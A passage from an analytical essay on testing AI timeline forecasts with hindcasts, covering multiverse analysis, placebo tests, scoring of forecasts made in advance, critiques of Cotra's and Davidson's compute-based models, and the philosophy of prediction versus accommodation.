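| Growth in spending to 2020 | None, 3 times, 100 times |
| Growth in computation per dollar, by window | 2.5 times, 5 times |
| Anchor | Five values of the requirement R |

Each forecast multiplies the proxy's value by the growth in spending and the improvement in hardware. With translation as the proxy, a hundredfold rise in spending and the slower hardware trend, the forecast is 10^21 × 100 × 2.5 = 2.5 × 10^23, which is almost exactly right. Reporting only this variant would make the model look excellent.

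The analyst decided beforehand to count a forecast as near if it fell between 10^23 and 10^24. Of the 120 variants, 15 (12.5%) produce forecasts in that range. The median forecast is 7.5 × 10^21, which is 40 times too low, and the highest forecast is 20,000 times the lowest.

The five anchors don't affect any of these numbers, because they set the requirement for transformative AI and the target is only the size of a training run. The 120 variants therefore contain 24 different forecasts, and the 15 successes are three forecasts counted five times each. The share of successes is the same, but reporting 15 instead of three makes the evidence seem much stronger.

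Weights can change the result too. Suppose the blinded group gives image recognition 40% of the weight, games 30%, translation 20% and language 10%. It assigns a 50% chance to flat spending, 40% to a threefold rise and 10% to a hundredfold rise, and weights the two windows equally. The forecasts near the target have a combined weight of only 3.5%.

A fixed band is easy to explain but scores a forecast of 9 × 10^22 the same as one of 9 × 10^19. The continuous ranked probability score avoids this by comparing the whole forecast distribution with the outcome and penalising probability more the further it lies from that outcome. For a single-number forecast, the score is the absolute error, which would be measured here in orders of magnitude. Either rule is fine as long as the analyst picks it before seeing the forecasts.

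### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

Psychologists developed this approach for a similar problem. Researchers can exclude, transform and code the same raw data in several reasonable ways, which can lead to different results. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) recommended running the analysis on every dataset that reasonable choices would produce. Their example, the effect of fertility on religiosity and political attitudes, showed that analysing a single dataset can mislead.

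Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson's specification curve, published in 2020, plots the results of all the analyses from smallest to largest, with a panel underneath showing which choices produced each one. To test the results, researchers shuffle the data so that no real effect remains, rerun all the analyses many times, and see how often the shuffled data give a curve as extreme as the real one.

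The picture would be useful for a hindcast. In the invented example, the panel would show that all three successful forecasts assume a hundredfold rise in spending, so readers would learn that the model forecasts GPT-3 if one assumes that companies will spend vastly more on training. The shuffling test does not work for a hindcast of one training run, because there is only one outcome to shuffle.

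Running every variant on the list prevents an analyst from reporting only the best ones, but the analyst still chooses what goes on the list. If the analyst drops the hundredfold path, none of the remaining 16 forecasts lands near the target. If the analyst adds a thousandfold path, six of 32 (19%) do. *Multicurious*, a guide to the method (Short et al., 2026), notes that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely rest on strong theory, so an analyst could find some argument for either list.

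*Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) points out that researchers can selectively add or omit analysis pathways, and proposes having a crowd list them instead. That would stop one analyst's preferences from deciding the result. But nearly everyone in a crowd assembled today would think of a hundredfold rise in spending, because they have since seen spending on that scale. For a hindcast, the options should come from documents of the time, which a crowd could help search.

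The computing is minimal, since a model like this runs in a spreadsheet. The main drawback is that the analyst has to publish "12.5% of the variants came close" instead of a near-perfect forecast.

### Walk-forward tests and logs

In a walk-forward test, an analyst fits a rule to the data up to one date, forecasts the next few years, then moves the date forward and repeats. For training computation, the rule might fit a trend to the previous six years and forecast two years ahead, at the end of each year from 2010 to 2018. This gives nine forecasts instead of one. The forecast from the end of 2014 would probably be far too low because of AlphaGo, and a single hindcast from 2016 would not reveal that error.

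The test keeps later data out of the fit and makes it harder to choose a flattering vantage date. But the nine forecasts overlap and cover only five separate two-year periods. The analyst also knows the whole record when choosing six years of data and a two-year horizon. Trying four, five and seven years as well and keeping the best would be data snooping again. A proper version would need point-in-time data for nine dates, which would multiply the most demanding part of the protocol.

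A log records the settings and result of every run and the reason for every change. Readers can use it to count the variants the analyst tried, a number that the corrections used in finance depend on. They can also check whether people looked as hard for mistakes in results they liked as in results they disliked. The AI 2027 team's bug was found because one curve fitted the past badly, and a log of all checks would show how closely anyone had examined the curves that fitted well.

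Keeping a log takes little effort, although it gives critics a list of failed attempts. The log cannot include what the analyst learned before starting it, and a dishonest analyst can experiment privately and begin the log afterwards.

### Placebo hindcasts

Multiverse analysis and logs don't show whether the method would have forecast success for any technology, regardless of how it turned out. One way to test this is to run the method on technologies that people expected to keep improving but that stopped, much as a drug trial includes a placebo group.

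Processor speed is a good candidate. Intel's fastest desktop chip ran at 33 megahertz in 1990 and at 1.5 gigahertz in 2000, about 45 times faster. At that rate, chips would have reached 68 gigahertz in 2010. Intel's desktop chips that year ran at less than 4 gigahertz, largely because faster ones produced too much heat, so the forecast is at least 17 times too high. Transistor counts kept growing throughout, so a forecaster who predicted them correctly would still have been wrong about speed. A model that expects ability to keep rising with computation could fail in the same way.

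Airliners are another example. They got faster for decades, and in the 1960s the American government paid Boeing to design one that would fly at nearly three times the speed of sound. Congress ended the project in 1971, and today's airliners are no faster than the jets of that time.

A fair test also needs technologies that kept improving, such as solar panels. Suppose an analyst runs the method on five technologies that kept improving and five that stalled, and it gives continued growth an average probability of 70% in both groups. A 70% forecast for AI would then reflect only the method's tendency to extend trends. If the averages were 70% for the technologies that kept improving and 40% for those that stalled, the method would be detecting some real difference between them.

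Placebo tests on other technologies help with a kind of hindsight that clean data cannot remove, which is choosing a method because it would have been right about AI. But the analyst also knows which technologies stalled, and might use more cautious settings for them or choose placebos that the method handles well. To limit this, someone else could pick the cases, remove the names and dates, and mix the data with the AI series. That works for fitting trends but not for the biological anchors, since airliners and processors have nothing that corresponds to the computation done by a brain. Each added technology also takes more work, because it needs its own point-in-time data.

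### Applying the deflated Sharpe ratio to an AI forecast

One could correct a published forecast for the search that produced it instead of rerunning the model with better safeguards. *The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026), a self-published book, tries to do this with the deflated Sharpe ratio. Kacper Saks, an engineer who builds trading systems, became interested in the problem after six or seven of his own strategies looked spectacular in backtests and then collapsed.

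He argues that the best-known AI timelines resemble those backtests. Forecasters fit a trend to one period, extend it, and give an interval that doesn't allow for the other trends they could have fitted. His chapter on walk-forward testing sensibly proposes scoring each forecast, as it stood on its publication date, against what has happened since. By his count, five of the seven forecasts he studies already cover some years that can be scored. But the chapter applies this only "at the level of concept", and his later table of deflated scores for individual forecasts still marks every one as pending.

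The calculation he did carry out concerns Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* argued that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. It goes as follows:

1. Give the forecast's past trend a score that plays the part of the Sharpe ratio. Saks uses 2.5, from 12 yearly observations.
2. Estimate how many alternative forecasts people implicitly tried. Saks takes a range of 7 to 189 and uses its geometric mean, 36.
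3. Work out the best score to expect from 36 useless forecasts, which is 2.15, and from it the probability that the observed score reflects more than luck. This comes to 71.5%.
4. Widen the forecast's interval by the remaining 28.5%.

Aschenbrenner gave no interval in years, so Saks constructed one from 2025 to 2029. After the correction, the interval is 1.285 times as wide and runs to early 2030.

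Saks had written down in advance that the widening factor would be at least 2.3. He reports at the start of the book that this prediction failed, and he blames his own overconfidence, saying that the framework worked. But the prediction could not have come true, because in both of his worked examples the factor is one plus a probability, which cannot exceed 2. The prediction was also about the output of his own formula, so its success would not have shown whether AI forecasts are too narrow.

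The 1.285 depends on inputs that nobody measured. The score of 2.5 and the 12 observations match those of an invented forecast that Saks uses elsewhere to explain the method. The table shows what his formula gives when only one input changes.

| Input | Interval widens by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Saks's own values | 1.29 |
| 7 trials instead of 36 | 1.03 |
| 189 trials instead of 36 | 1.66 |
| Observed score of 1 instead of 2.5 | 2.00 |
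| Expected best score divided by √12 | 1.00 |

The last row concerns an apparent slip in Saks's worked figures, which should multiply the expected best score by the spread of scores among the useless forecasts but don't. With 12 observations, luck alone gives a spread of about 1/√12, or 0.29. Saks's approximation for large numbers of trials includes this factor. Adding it to the worked figures lowers the expected best score from 2.15 to 0.62, and the correction then has almost no effect.

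The number of trials is a guess even within Saks's range. The lower end is meant to count the variants a forecaster discloses, and the upper end comes from stand-ins such as citations, publication rates and computing budgets. This works badly for the most open forecasters. METR tested how its trend changed under about 10,000 combinations of choices, so by Saks's rule it made at least that many trials. That is far above his upper estimates, and he treats it as an anomaly and gives no single number. But METR varied its choices to show how uncertain its result was, not to find the best-looking one. A correction that counts both uses as trials would penalise forecasters for being careful.

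Finance's formula also assumes that observations are independent and come from a stable process, but AI progress follows a trend, and a good or bad year tends to affect the next. To account for this, Saks proposes removing the trend and then estimating the uncertainty by resampling blocks of the data. When he tested a revised version of the procedure on simulated data, it needed 20 observations to be reliable if successive values had a correlation of 0.3, 50 if the correlation was 0.5, and more than 60 if it was 0.7, but he has only 12 observations. The ordinary formula for independent data also gives exactly the 71.5% in the Aschenbrenner example, so that figure does not seem to have been calculated with the resampling.

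Saks labels these results speculative and publishes his failed tests. He is right that an undisclosed search makes a forecast look more certain than it is, but his figure does not measure how much more. For a hindcast, listing and running the alternatives is better than guessing how many there were.

### Scoring forecasts made in advance

Another safeguard is to score forecasts recorded before the outcomes were known, which avoids look-ahead bias. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast how AI would develop by the end of 2025. Most worked in AI or had studied it, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

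| Question | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
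| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median benchmark forecasts were mostly close to the actual results, and Cotra came third in the survey. But forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern threefold. Some of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI calculated that tripling the correct December figure would still have given only $19.2 billion.

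Scores here also depend on which outcomes evaluators treat as true, as they did for Croushore and Stark's economic forecasts. The OSWorld result rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its review. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks. The question of whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion had no answer because the company dropped the category.

The survey also shows that a year of scores is weak evidence about longer forecasts. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI adds that someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is a long way off, if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to progress towards it.

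Grading a scenario takes more judgement. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 rather than in June as predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a predicted 85%.

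The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. It combines the scores for each category of prediction, whereas the 15 individual predictions have a mean score of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computation, which grew mostly on schedule, and the graders did not want one topic to dominate. Their reason is sound, but they chose the method after seeing the results. They also got two scores for the time horizon. It progressed at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model that reached superhuman coding in March 2027, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve readers saw on the mistaken graph.

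New information can also change a forecast's starting point. After publishing the scenario, the team lowered its estimate of how much AI tools had been speeding up research in early 2025. One of the graders explained in a discussion on Second Thoughts that this revision was the main reason that category scored only 17%. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's post, a grader added that the scenario had "arguably" been treated too harshly. To measure the pace of change fairly, the graders would need to estimate the starting and final levels in the same way.

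By August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%. It had dropped older predictions from the evaluation, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025 and computation in late 2025. Removing the slow SWE-bench result raises the average, while removing computation probably lowers it, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise from 65% reflects faster progress. A grader could avoid this problem by fixing the list of predictions and the averaging rule when the forecast comes out, as in the protocol above.

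Looking for matches between a scenario and later events is even less reliable. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by a forecaster who worked on the original timelines, lists many parallels, such as defence contracts and an AI model that became good at hacking by learning to code. The forecaster found them striking enough to move a forecast for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031, but admits having no way to measure how many details were right. The update mentions one notable difference, that China has a larger role in the scenario. Someone listing the details that didn't happen might have formed a different impression.

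The main drawback of frozen forecasts is the wait for results. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, needed eight editions, from 2018 to 2025, to accumulate 69 graded forecasts, even though each covered only the following 12 months. A two-year scorecard that grades Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* claim by claim still marks its 2027 forecast as open. Results are also hard to interpret without probabilities. The State of AI Report had 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, and a 48% hit rate would be poor for safe predictions but excellent for bold ones.

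Analysts could make better use of the wait for outcomes by freezing more than one forecast. Someone building a timeline model today can publish all 120 variants, their weights and the scoring rule, and run them again unchanged in 2030. Each variant would then be a real forecast, including those that now look implausible, and nobody would have to guess which variants a reasonable person would have considered in 2026.

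## How much can a hindcast still show if hindsight shaped it?

Forecasts frozen today will take years to score, but parts of Cotra's 2020 forecast can already be checked. People disagree about how well it did, largely over how much credit an old model deserves when it gives a sensible answer only after being corrected with later data.

### Cotra's inputs against the record

In February 2026 Scott Alexander asked on Astral Codex Ten why Cotra's biological anchors report, whose premises had held up well, gave a date that he now thought was 20 years too late. He relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, which compared the assumptions in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, the successor to biological anchors, with growth rates measured by Epoch AI. By Alexander's account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year, and it grew about 10.7 times. They were close on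 spending and on the price of computation, but they ignored the growing length of training runs. Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which they put at 1.3 times a year and Epoch AI put at 3. Their estimate was low because Cotra had started from the ImageNet estimate and reduced it.

Alexander thinks correcting this one input would have brought Cotra's date close to today's forecasts. The simplified calculation used earlier, in which effective compute must grow ten-million-fold after 2025, supports him. That growth takes 12.6 years at 3.6 times a year. Replacing only the algorithmic rate raises the growth to 8.3 times a year and shortens the time to 7.6 years, while correcting every input shortens it to 6.8 years.

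Crox's own write-up, which he posted on the forum LessWrong in early 2025, gives different figures, with a measured rate of about 12 times a year and an assumed rate of 2.5 times a year.

| Growth in effective compute | Years to grow ten-million-fold |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times a year (assumed, Crox) | 17.6 |
| 3.6 times a year (assumed, Alexander) | 12.6 |
| 10.7 times a year (measured, Alexander) | 6.8 |
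| 12 times a year (measured, Crox) | 6.5 |

The two measured figures differ because they come from two ways of calculating the growth in physical computation. Epoch AI found that spending on training runs grew 2.6 times a year and hardware became 35% more efficient each year, which together give growth of about 3.5 times a year. It also measured computation directly and found growth of 4.6 times a year. Alexander's figure is close to 3.5, while Crox rounded 4.6 to between 4 and 5. Choosing one figure over the other moves the date by only a few months.

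The gap between the assumed figures matters more. Crox's 2.5 is for the default settings of Davidson's interactive model. Cotra's own assumptions give growth of about 2.4 times a year after 2025 but about 5 times a year before then. The earlier figure is higher because she had spending rise to $1 billion by 2025, and that alone is nearly threefold growth a year from GPT-3's cost of about $5 million. Alexander's 3.6 is between these two figures, so it may be an average over some longer period. He gives the same figure for the measured growth in physical computation, so it could also be a mistake. Depending on the baseline, Cotra's error was a factor of two, three or nearly five a year.

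Before the data came in, some people had already criticised the part of the model that turned out to be wrong. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that the forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image classifiers, though his main complaint was about hardware prices. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed two years after the report that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also objected that the model used single values for its growth rates instead of distributions, which made it overconfident. It gave less than 10% probability to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

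### What moved Davidson's date to 2030

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox runs it with Epoch AI's numbers. But Crox made two changes, and the growth rates account for only about half of the shift in the date.

| Version of Davidson's model | Date for full automation |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 2040 |
| With Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| With a lower requirement | 2032 |
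| With both | Late 2028 |

The requirement in Davidson's model is the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do every task in the economy. His central value was 10^36 operations, and he assumed that an AI that can do all tasks takes a million times as much effective compute to train as one that can do 1% of them. Crox judged that the best systems of late 2024, which he put at around 10^27 operations, could already automate about 2.5% of AI research and development. Counting up from there gives a requirement of about 2 × 10^32, 5,000 times lower than Davidson's.

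Crox built three scenarios with different assumptions about future growth and reported a mean date of 2030. The central scenario gives 2027 or 2028, the aggressive one 2026 and the conservative one 2035.

With the measured growth rates and the original requirement, Davidson's model still gives a date in the mid-2030s, so it is misleading to say that only its growth rates were wrong. Crox's requirement depends on his estimate of 2.5%, which he based on a test of research engineering, interviews with researchers and his own judgement. He acknowledged that the true figure could be as low as 0.25% or as high as 15%.

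### Agreement with opinion

Alexander wrote that 2030 "matches the current vibes", and he counts this in the method's favor. He argues that if correcting one or two numbers is enough to produce a forecast that would have seemed prescient six years later, then this kind of forecasting is worth doing.

No one knows whether 2030 is right, so the corrected model has matched a widely held opinion but hasn't yet predicted anything. People moved their dates earlier partly because they had watched the same growth that Crox put into the model, so their dates and the model's would have moved in the same direction whether or not the model is sound.

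Forecasters' opinions also change. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. If most forecasters did the same, the corrected version of Davidson's model would go from being judged accurate to being judged too early, without any new measurement of AI. Readers raised this problem under Alexander's post, and one asked how anybody could say that Davidson's 2043 had failed when it is still 2026. Alexander conceded on Astral Codex Ten that nobody knows for sure, but argued that the forecast depends on a rate of algorithmic progress now known to be wrong. This argument supports the narrower claim that Cotra's and Davidson's reasons for their dates were partly mistaken.

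Another commenter doubted that one can correct a single parameter on its own. Perhaps social pressure had more or less settled the date, and Cotra would have unconsciously offset a faster algorithmic rate by adjusting another input to keep the answer reasonable. If so, the corrected run doesn't show what her method would have produced with better data, because the other inputs would have changed too.

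Alexander replied that Cotra had little room to adjust, since there was only one suitable study of algorithmic progress, and that rounding its estimate up would still have given a date much too late. The commenter answered that Cotra listed about five changes that shortened her timeline in her 2022 update, none of which simply raised the algorithmic rate, so a reasonable person could have reached an earlier date in other ways. Both points seem right, because the algorithmic rate was fairly constrained but the model as a whole wasn't. Nobody can now establish which date Cotra would have published.

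A few parts of Crox's forecast can be checked against what happened. In his central scenario, the revenue of the leading AI companies rose three- to tenfold during 2025. According to the figures in Epoch AI's survey review, the revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose a little under fivefold. In his aggressive scenario, by around the end of 2025 AI systems would beat human researchers, or get close to full marks, on nearly every test published by 2024. FrontierMath was one of his examples, and the best score on it was about 41%. These results are better evidence than the agreement on 2030, but they are still a weak test because they cover only one year and the revenue range was so wide.

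### The case against the half-defence

A critic on LessWrong rejected even Alexander's partial defence, mainly because multiplying rough guesses works only when each guess is roughly right. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically off by less than a factor of five. But if one guess has no basis in reality, neither does the answer. The critic thinks the estimate of the computation needed for human-level AI was such a guess.

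Alexander defends the anchors by arguing that the high and low ones cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with feedback after hours or days, barely changes the forecast. The critic compared this to a government economist who expects 2.5% growth next year, with a 10% chance of the second coming of Christ and a 10% chance that aliens arrive with advanced technology. The two extremes might cancel out, but a minister would wonder where the rest of the forecast came from. This is a fair criticism of the process, but it doesn't show that the middle anchor is wrong, and Cotra had separate reasons for that one.

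The other disagreement is about whether AI has changed in a way the model could not have covered. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that new methods would overtake any extrapolation of existing ones. Alexander says no such shift has happened. The critic says one has, because since 2024 developers have trained models to reason at length before answering, which requires more computation to run a model and a smaller increase in computation to train it. GPT-5 probably took no more than about ten times the training computation of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation took about a hundred times as much as the one before. Commenters who defended Cotra answered that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it gave a one-off gain worth perhaps two years of progress.

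The way these models define algorithmic progress makes this hard to settle. In Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy, every kind of algorithmic progress counts as more effective compute per unit of physical computation. Long reasoning can count too, so the model can accommodate it afterwards. A supporter will then say that progress in effective compute stayed smooth, and a critic will say that the definition allowed no other result. The dispute would be easier to resolve if Cotra or Davidson had said in advance what kind of improvement would not count.

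The critic concluded that a forecast should be judged by whether it was correct, and that Cotra's was bad and Yudkowsky's much better. But Cotra's median was 2050, so the critic, like Alexander, is scoring her forecast against what people expect in 2026.

### Conditional hindcasts

Climate scientists have a way to separate a model's errors from errors in its inputs. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007, and found that ten were consistent with the warming that followed. But a climate model takes future emissions as an input, and its builders do not claim to predict them. So Hausfather and colleagues also compared projected and observed warming per unit of forcing, the extra heating caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. By this measure 14 of the 17 were consistent.

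Suppose a model forecast 0.9 degrees of warming from a rise in forcing of 1.5 watts per square metre, but the world warmed by 0.6 degrees while forcing rose by 1 watt. The forecast was 50% too high. But the model and the world both warmed by 0.6 degrees per watt, so the model's physics was right and the error came from the emissions it assumed. James Hansen's 1988 projection had a similar error. Its middle scenario warmed about 50% too fast, largely because emissions of methane and of the gases that damage the ozone layer grew less than he had assumed.

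Hausfather and colleagues' test is a conditional hindcast, in which the analyst gives the model the true later values of its inputs and so tests only its structure. Using later data for the inputs is not look-ahead bias as long as the analyst doesn't present the result as something people could have forecast at the time. Crox's update of Davidson's model also replaced assumed growth rates with measured ones, but the model's output is the date of an event that hasn't happened, so it can't yet be compared with observations, as Hausfather and colleagues compared theirs with thermometer readings.

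A hindcast can test a model on an output that can be measured now, but some outputs make the test empty. If the target is the computation in the largest training run, and the analyst supplies the true spending and the true number of operations per dollar, the model cannot fail, because computation is the product of the two. Algorithmic progress causes a similar problem. Its measured rate already depends on test scores, so an analyst who supplies that rate and then checks the model's predictions of scores has given the model some of the information it is supposed to predict.

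A better test would use the model's predictions about ability. Finnveden's 2020 curves are suitable because they relate a language model's size and amount of training data to its test scores. An analyst could enter the actual figures for every large model since then whose developer has published them, and compare the predicted scores with the real ones. Finnveden fixed the curves in 2020, so nobody could have adjusted them to fit the later scores.

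Davidson's model can also be tested this way, and Crox's numbers can be read as such a test. With the original requirement of 10^36, an AI that automates 2.5% of tasks needs about 5 × 10^30 operations of effective compute. Crox thought that systems with about 10^27 already automated that share. If he was right, the model's structure failed a conditional test by a factor of 5,000, even with the true inputs. He then lowered the requirement until the model agreed with 2024. This is a reasonable way to improve a forecast, but the agreement is no longer evidence for the model.

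The climate comparison is also weak because the models have different purposes. People excuse errors in Hansen's emissions scenarios because his model was not meant to forecast treaties. Users of a timeline model want a date, which depends heavily on how fast spending grows and algorithms improve. If nobody can forecast those inputs, the model could pass every conditional test and still be useless for planning.

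### Accounting for the past

Jacob Cannell, who published his own brain-based forecast in 2022, thinks that timeline models are tested too little, and that a model's credibility should depend on how well it accounts for existing AI results. He sketched a model that relates what a network can do to the computation used to train it, and claimed that it fits past results for both brains and machines. As he understood it, Biological anchors isn't really meant to explain the past.

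Kokotajlo replied that biological anchors was still the best public model by many measures and accounted for the past reasonably well. He agreed that Cannell's model did better, but said Cannell had hardly argued for this. Cannell answered that making this argument was much of the point of his essay, and that he had described his method in enough detail for readers to work out roughly what it would give. He said that a full check on a larger dataset would take time, and that its value would depend mostly on how one scored the abilities of different systems.

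They also disagreed about whether biological anchors is a Bayesian model. Kokotajlo thought it clearly was. Cannell thought a Bayesian model must have an explicit term for the probability of the known evidence if the model is true, and a prior that penalises complexity. Cotra's model has probability distributions, but it doesn't include the record of past AI systems as evidence to explain.

Cannell suggested that the biological anchors method, if used to forecast human-level vision or hearing, would have put them much later than recent progress implies, and so must overestimate the requirements. Kokotajlo found this plausible. The claim can be roughly tested for vision. Suppose that training a brain-sized network with feedback after a second takes 10^31 operations, as in the example weights used earlier, and that vision uses a tenth of the brain. If the training data needed grow in proportion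 to the network's size, the requirement for vision falls a hundredfold, to 10^29. In 2015 a network called ResNet made fewer errors on ImageNet than a person who had practised the task, and training it took about 10^19 operations.

That is a gap of ten orders of magnitude, but the size of the failure depends on which system counts as matching human vision, and anyone making that choice today already knows the results. Sorting photographs into a thousand categories is a small part of what people do with their eyes, so a defender of biological anchors could say that human-level vision arrived much later or hasn't arrived yet. Cannell also said he hadn't looked at Cotra's report while writing his essay and would need to study it more closely to make the comparison properly.

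Cannell's standard would improve most timeline models, since a model that can't explain the results from 2012 to 2022 is unlikely to predict the next decade well. But Cannell knew those results when he built his own model. Philosophers of science have long debated whether a theory deserves credit for explaining what its author already knew.

### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers say that a theory predicts a result if its author did not use the result to build it, and accommodates the result if its author did. John Worrall, who has defended one version of this idea since the 1980s, is concerned less with whether the theory or the result came first than with whether the result was used to fix some adjustable part of the theory.

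Mercury's orbit shows the difference. Astronomers had known since 1859 that the orbit shifts slightly more each century than Newton's theory predicts. Some of them proposed an unseen planet and chose its mass and position to produce the shift. If such a planet exists, the shift is good evidence of where it is, but it isn't evidence that the planet exists. Einstein's general relativity, published in 1915, gives the right shift with nothing to adjust. Astronomers had known about the shift for over 50 years by then, but on Worrall's view it still fully supports the theory.

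Worrall's view is the most useful one for anyone running hindcasts, because it implies that old data can be a real test. On this view, we can use the growth rates measured from 2020 to 2025 to choose a version of biological anchors if the general idea is right, but they don't support the general idea. Something that follows from the idea without adjustment could support it, such as Cotra's assumption that abilities would keep rising fairly smoothly with effective compute.

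In 2004 Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argued that prediction has no special value in itself but can be evidence that a theory isn't overfitted. A wiggly curve drawn through every point in a dataset is overfitted, because it fits those points perfectly but misses new ones. If two scientists both follow a sound method that penalises needless complexity, the one who used more of the data will usually have the better theory, although she has predicted less. If we don't know how the scientists worked, a successful prediction is evidence that they didn't overfit, while a good fit to data they already had is not.

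Readers of a hindcast are normally in the second situation, because they can't see most of the analyst's choices. A complete log, like the one described in the protocol for a 2016 rerun, brings them somewhat closer to the first. Hitchcock and Sober's argument also explains why updating a model is good practice, even though the data used to update it can no longer test it. Someone forecasting 2035 should use all the data up to 2026, but should not then count the model's fit to those data as a successful prediction.

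Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl dispute even that last sentence in a 2013 paper on climate models. Modellers often tune uncertain quantities, such as the cooling effect of pollution, to match past temperatures, and many believe they must then test the model on separate data. Steele and Werndl show that, on a Bayesian view, the same data can be used to both tune and test the model. How well the data support the model depends on how probable they were under the whole model, averaged over the values the tuned quantities might have taken.

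For example, suppose there are two models of the largest training run of 2020. Model A has an adjustable growth rate and could have matched any of ten equally likely outcomes, while Model B could have matched only two. After tuning, both fit the true outcome exactly. That outcome had a probability of 10% under A and 50% under B, so it favours B by five to one, even though the modellers also used it for tuning. This ratio already includes the penalty for A's greater flexibility.

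The argument depends on knowing the range of outcomes each model allowed before anyone saw the result. Climate modellers can often get such a range from physics or laboratory measurements. In a 2016 rerun, an analyst who knows about GPT-3 has to reconstruct the range, and may sincerely believe growth rates that now look silly were never plausible. If that belief cuts A's range from ten outcomes to two, the models tie and the penalty for flexibility disappears. Steele and Werndl are probably right that double use of data is legitimate in principle, but in AI hindcasts the ranges are what hindsight distorts most.

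### What a pass or a failure is worth

Bayes' rule puts a size on the damage. The odds that a model is sound, meaning that its structure is good enough to forecast with, are the probability that it is sound divided by the probability that it isn't. After a test result,

new odds = old odds × P(result | sound) / P(result | unsound)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of sound models and 10% of unsound ones pass a test free of hindsight. When hindsight has shaped the choices, 95% of sound models and 80% of unsound ones pass. Suppose also that a reader initially gives the model a 20% chance of being sound, or odds of 1 to 4.

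| Result | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the model is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Clean test, pass | 6 | 60% |
| Clean test, failure | 0.44 | 10% |
| Test with hindsight, pass | 1.19 | 23% |
| Test with hindsight, failure | 0.25 | 6% |

Passing the test with hindsight barely changes the odds that a model is sound, because unsound models pass nearly as often as sound ones. Even if such passes were independent, it would take more than ten to equal one clean pass, and several hindcasts by the same analyst would not be independent. Failing the test with hindsight divides the odds by 4, compared with about 2.25 for the clean test, because a model that can't reproduce an outcome its author already knew probably has something wrong with it.

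This doesn't make hindsight useful, because before the test the reader should expect a pass 83% of the time, and would learn almost nothing from one.

Usually a reader doesn't know whether hindsight got in. Mixing the two tests in different proportions gives the following results.

| Chance that hindsight shaped the test | Pass multiplies the odds by | Failure divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 2.3 |
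| 10% | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 100% | 1.2 | 4.0 |

Even a 10% chance that hindsight shaped the hindcast cuts the multiplier by more than a third. At 50%, a pass is only slightly stronger evidence than if hindsight were certain, so an analyst has to make hindsight unlikely for a successful hindcast to be persuasive. One of the invented numbers is how often unsound models pass. The placebo hindcasts described earlier could replace it with a measured estimate, the share of stalled technologies for which a method wrongly forecasts growth.

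A failed hindcast is strong evidence against a model only if sound models rarely fail, and mistakes in code or data can make them fail. The AI 2027 model fit past data poorly partly because of a bug. If such mistakes made sound models fail 15% of the time, and unsound models failed 25% of the time, a failure would divide the odds that a model is sound by only 1.7.

Even with hindsight, the 2010 rerun described earlier that used the later growth rate fell about 100 times short of GPT-3. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that training computation follows a single smooth trend. The rerun from the end of 2016 lands almost exactly on GPT-3, but it depends on knowing that AlphaGo had started a new trend, so it provides about as much evidence as the 1.19 in the table.
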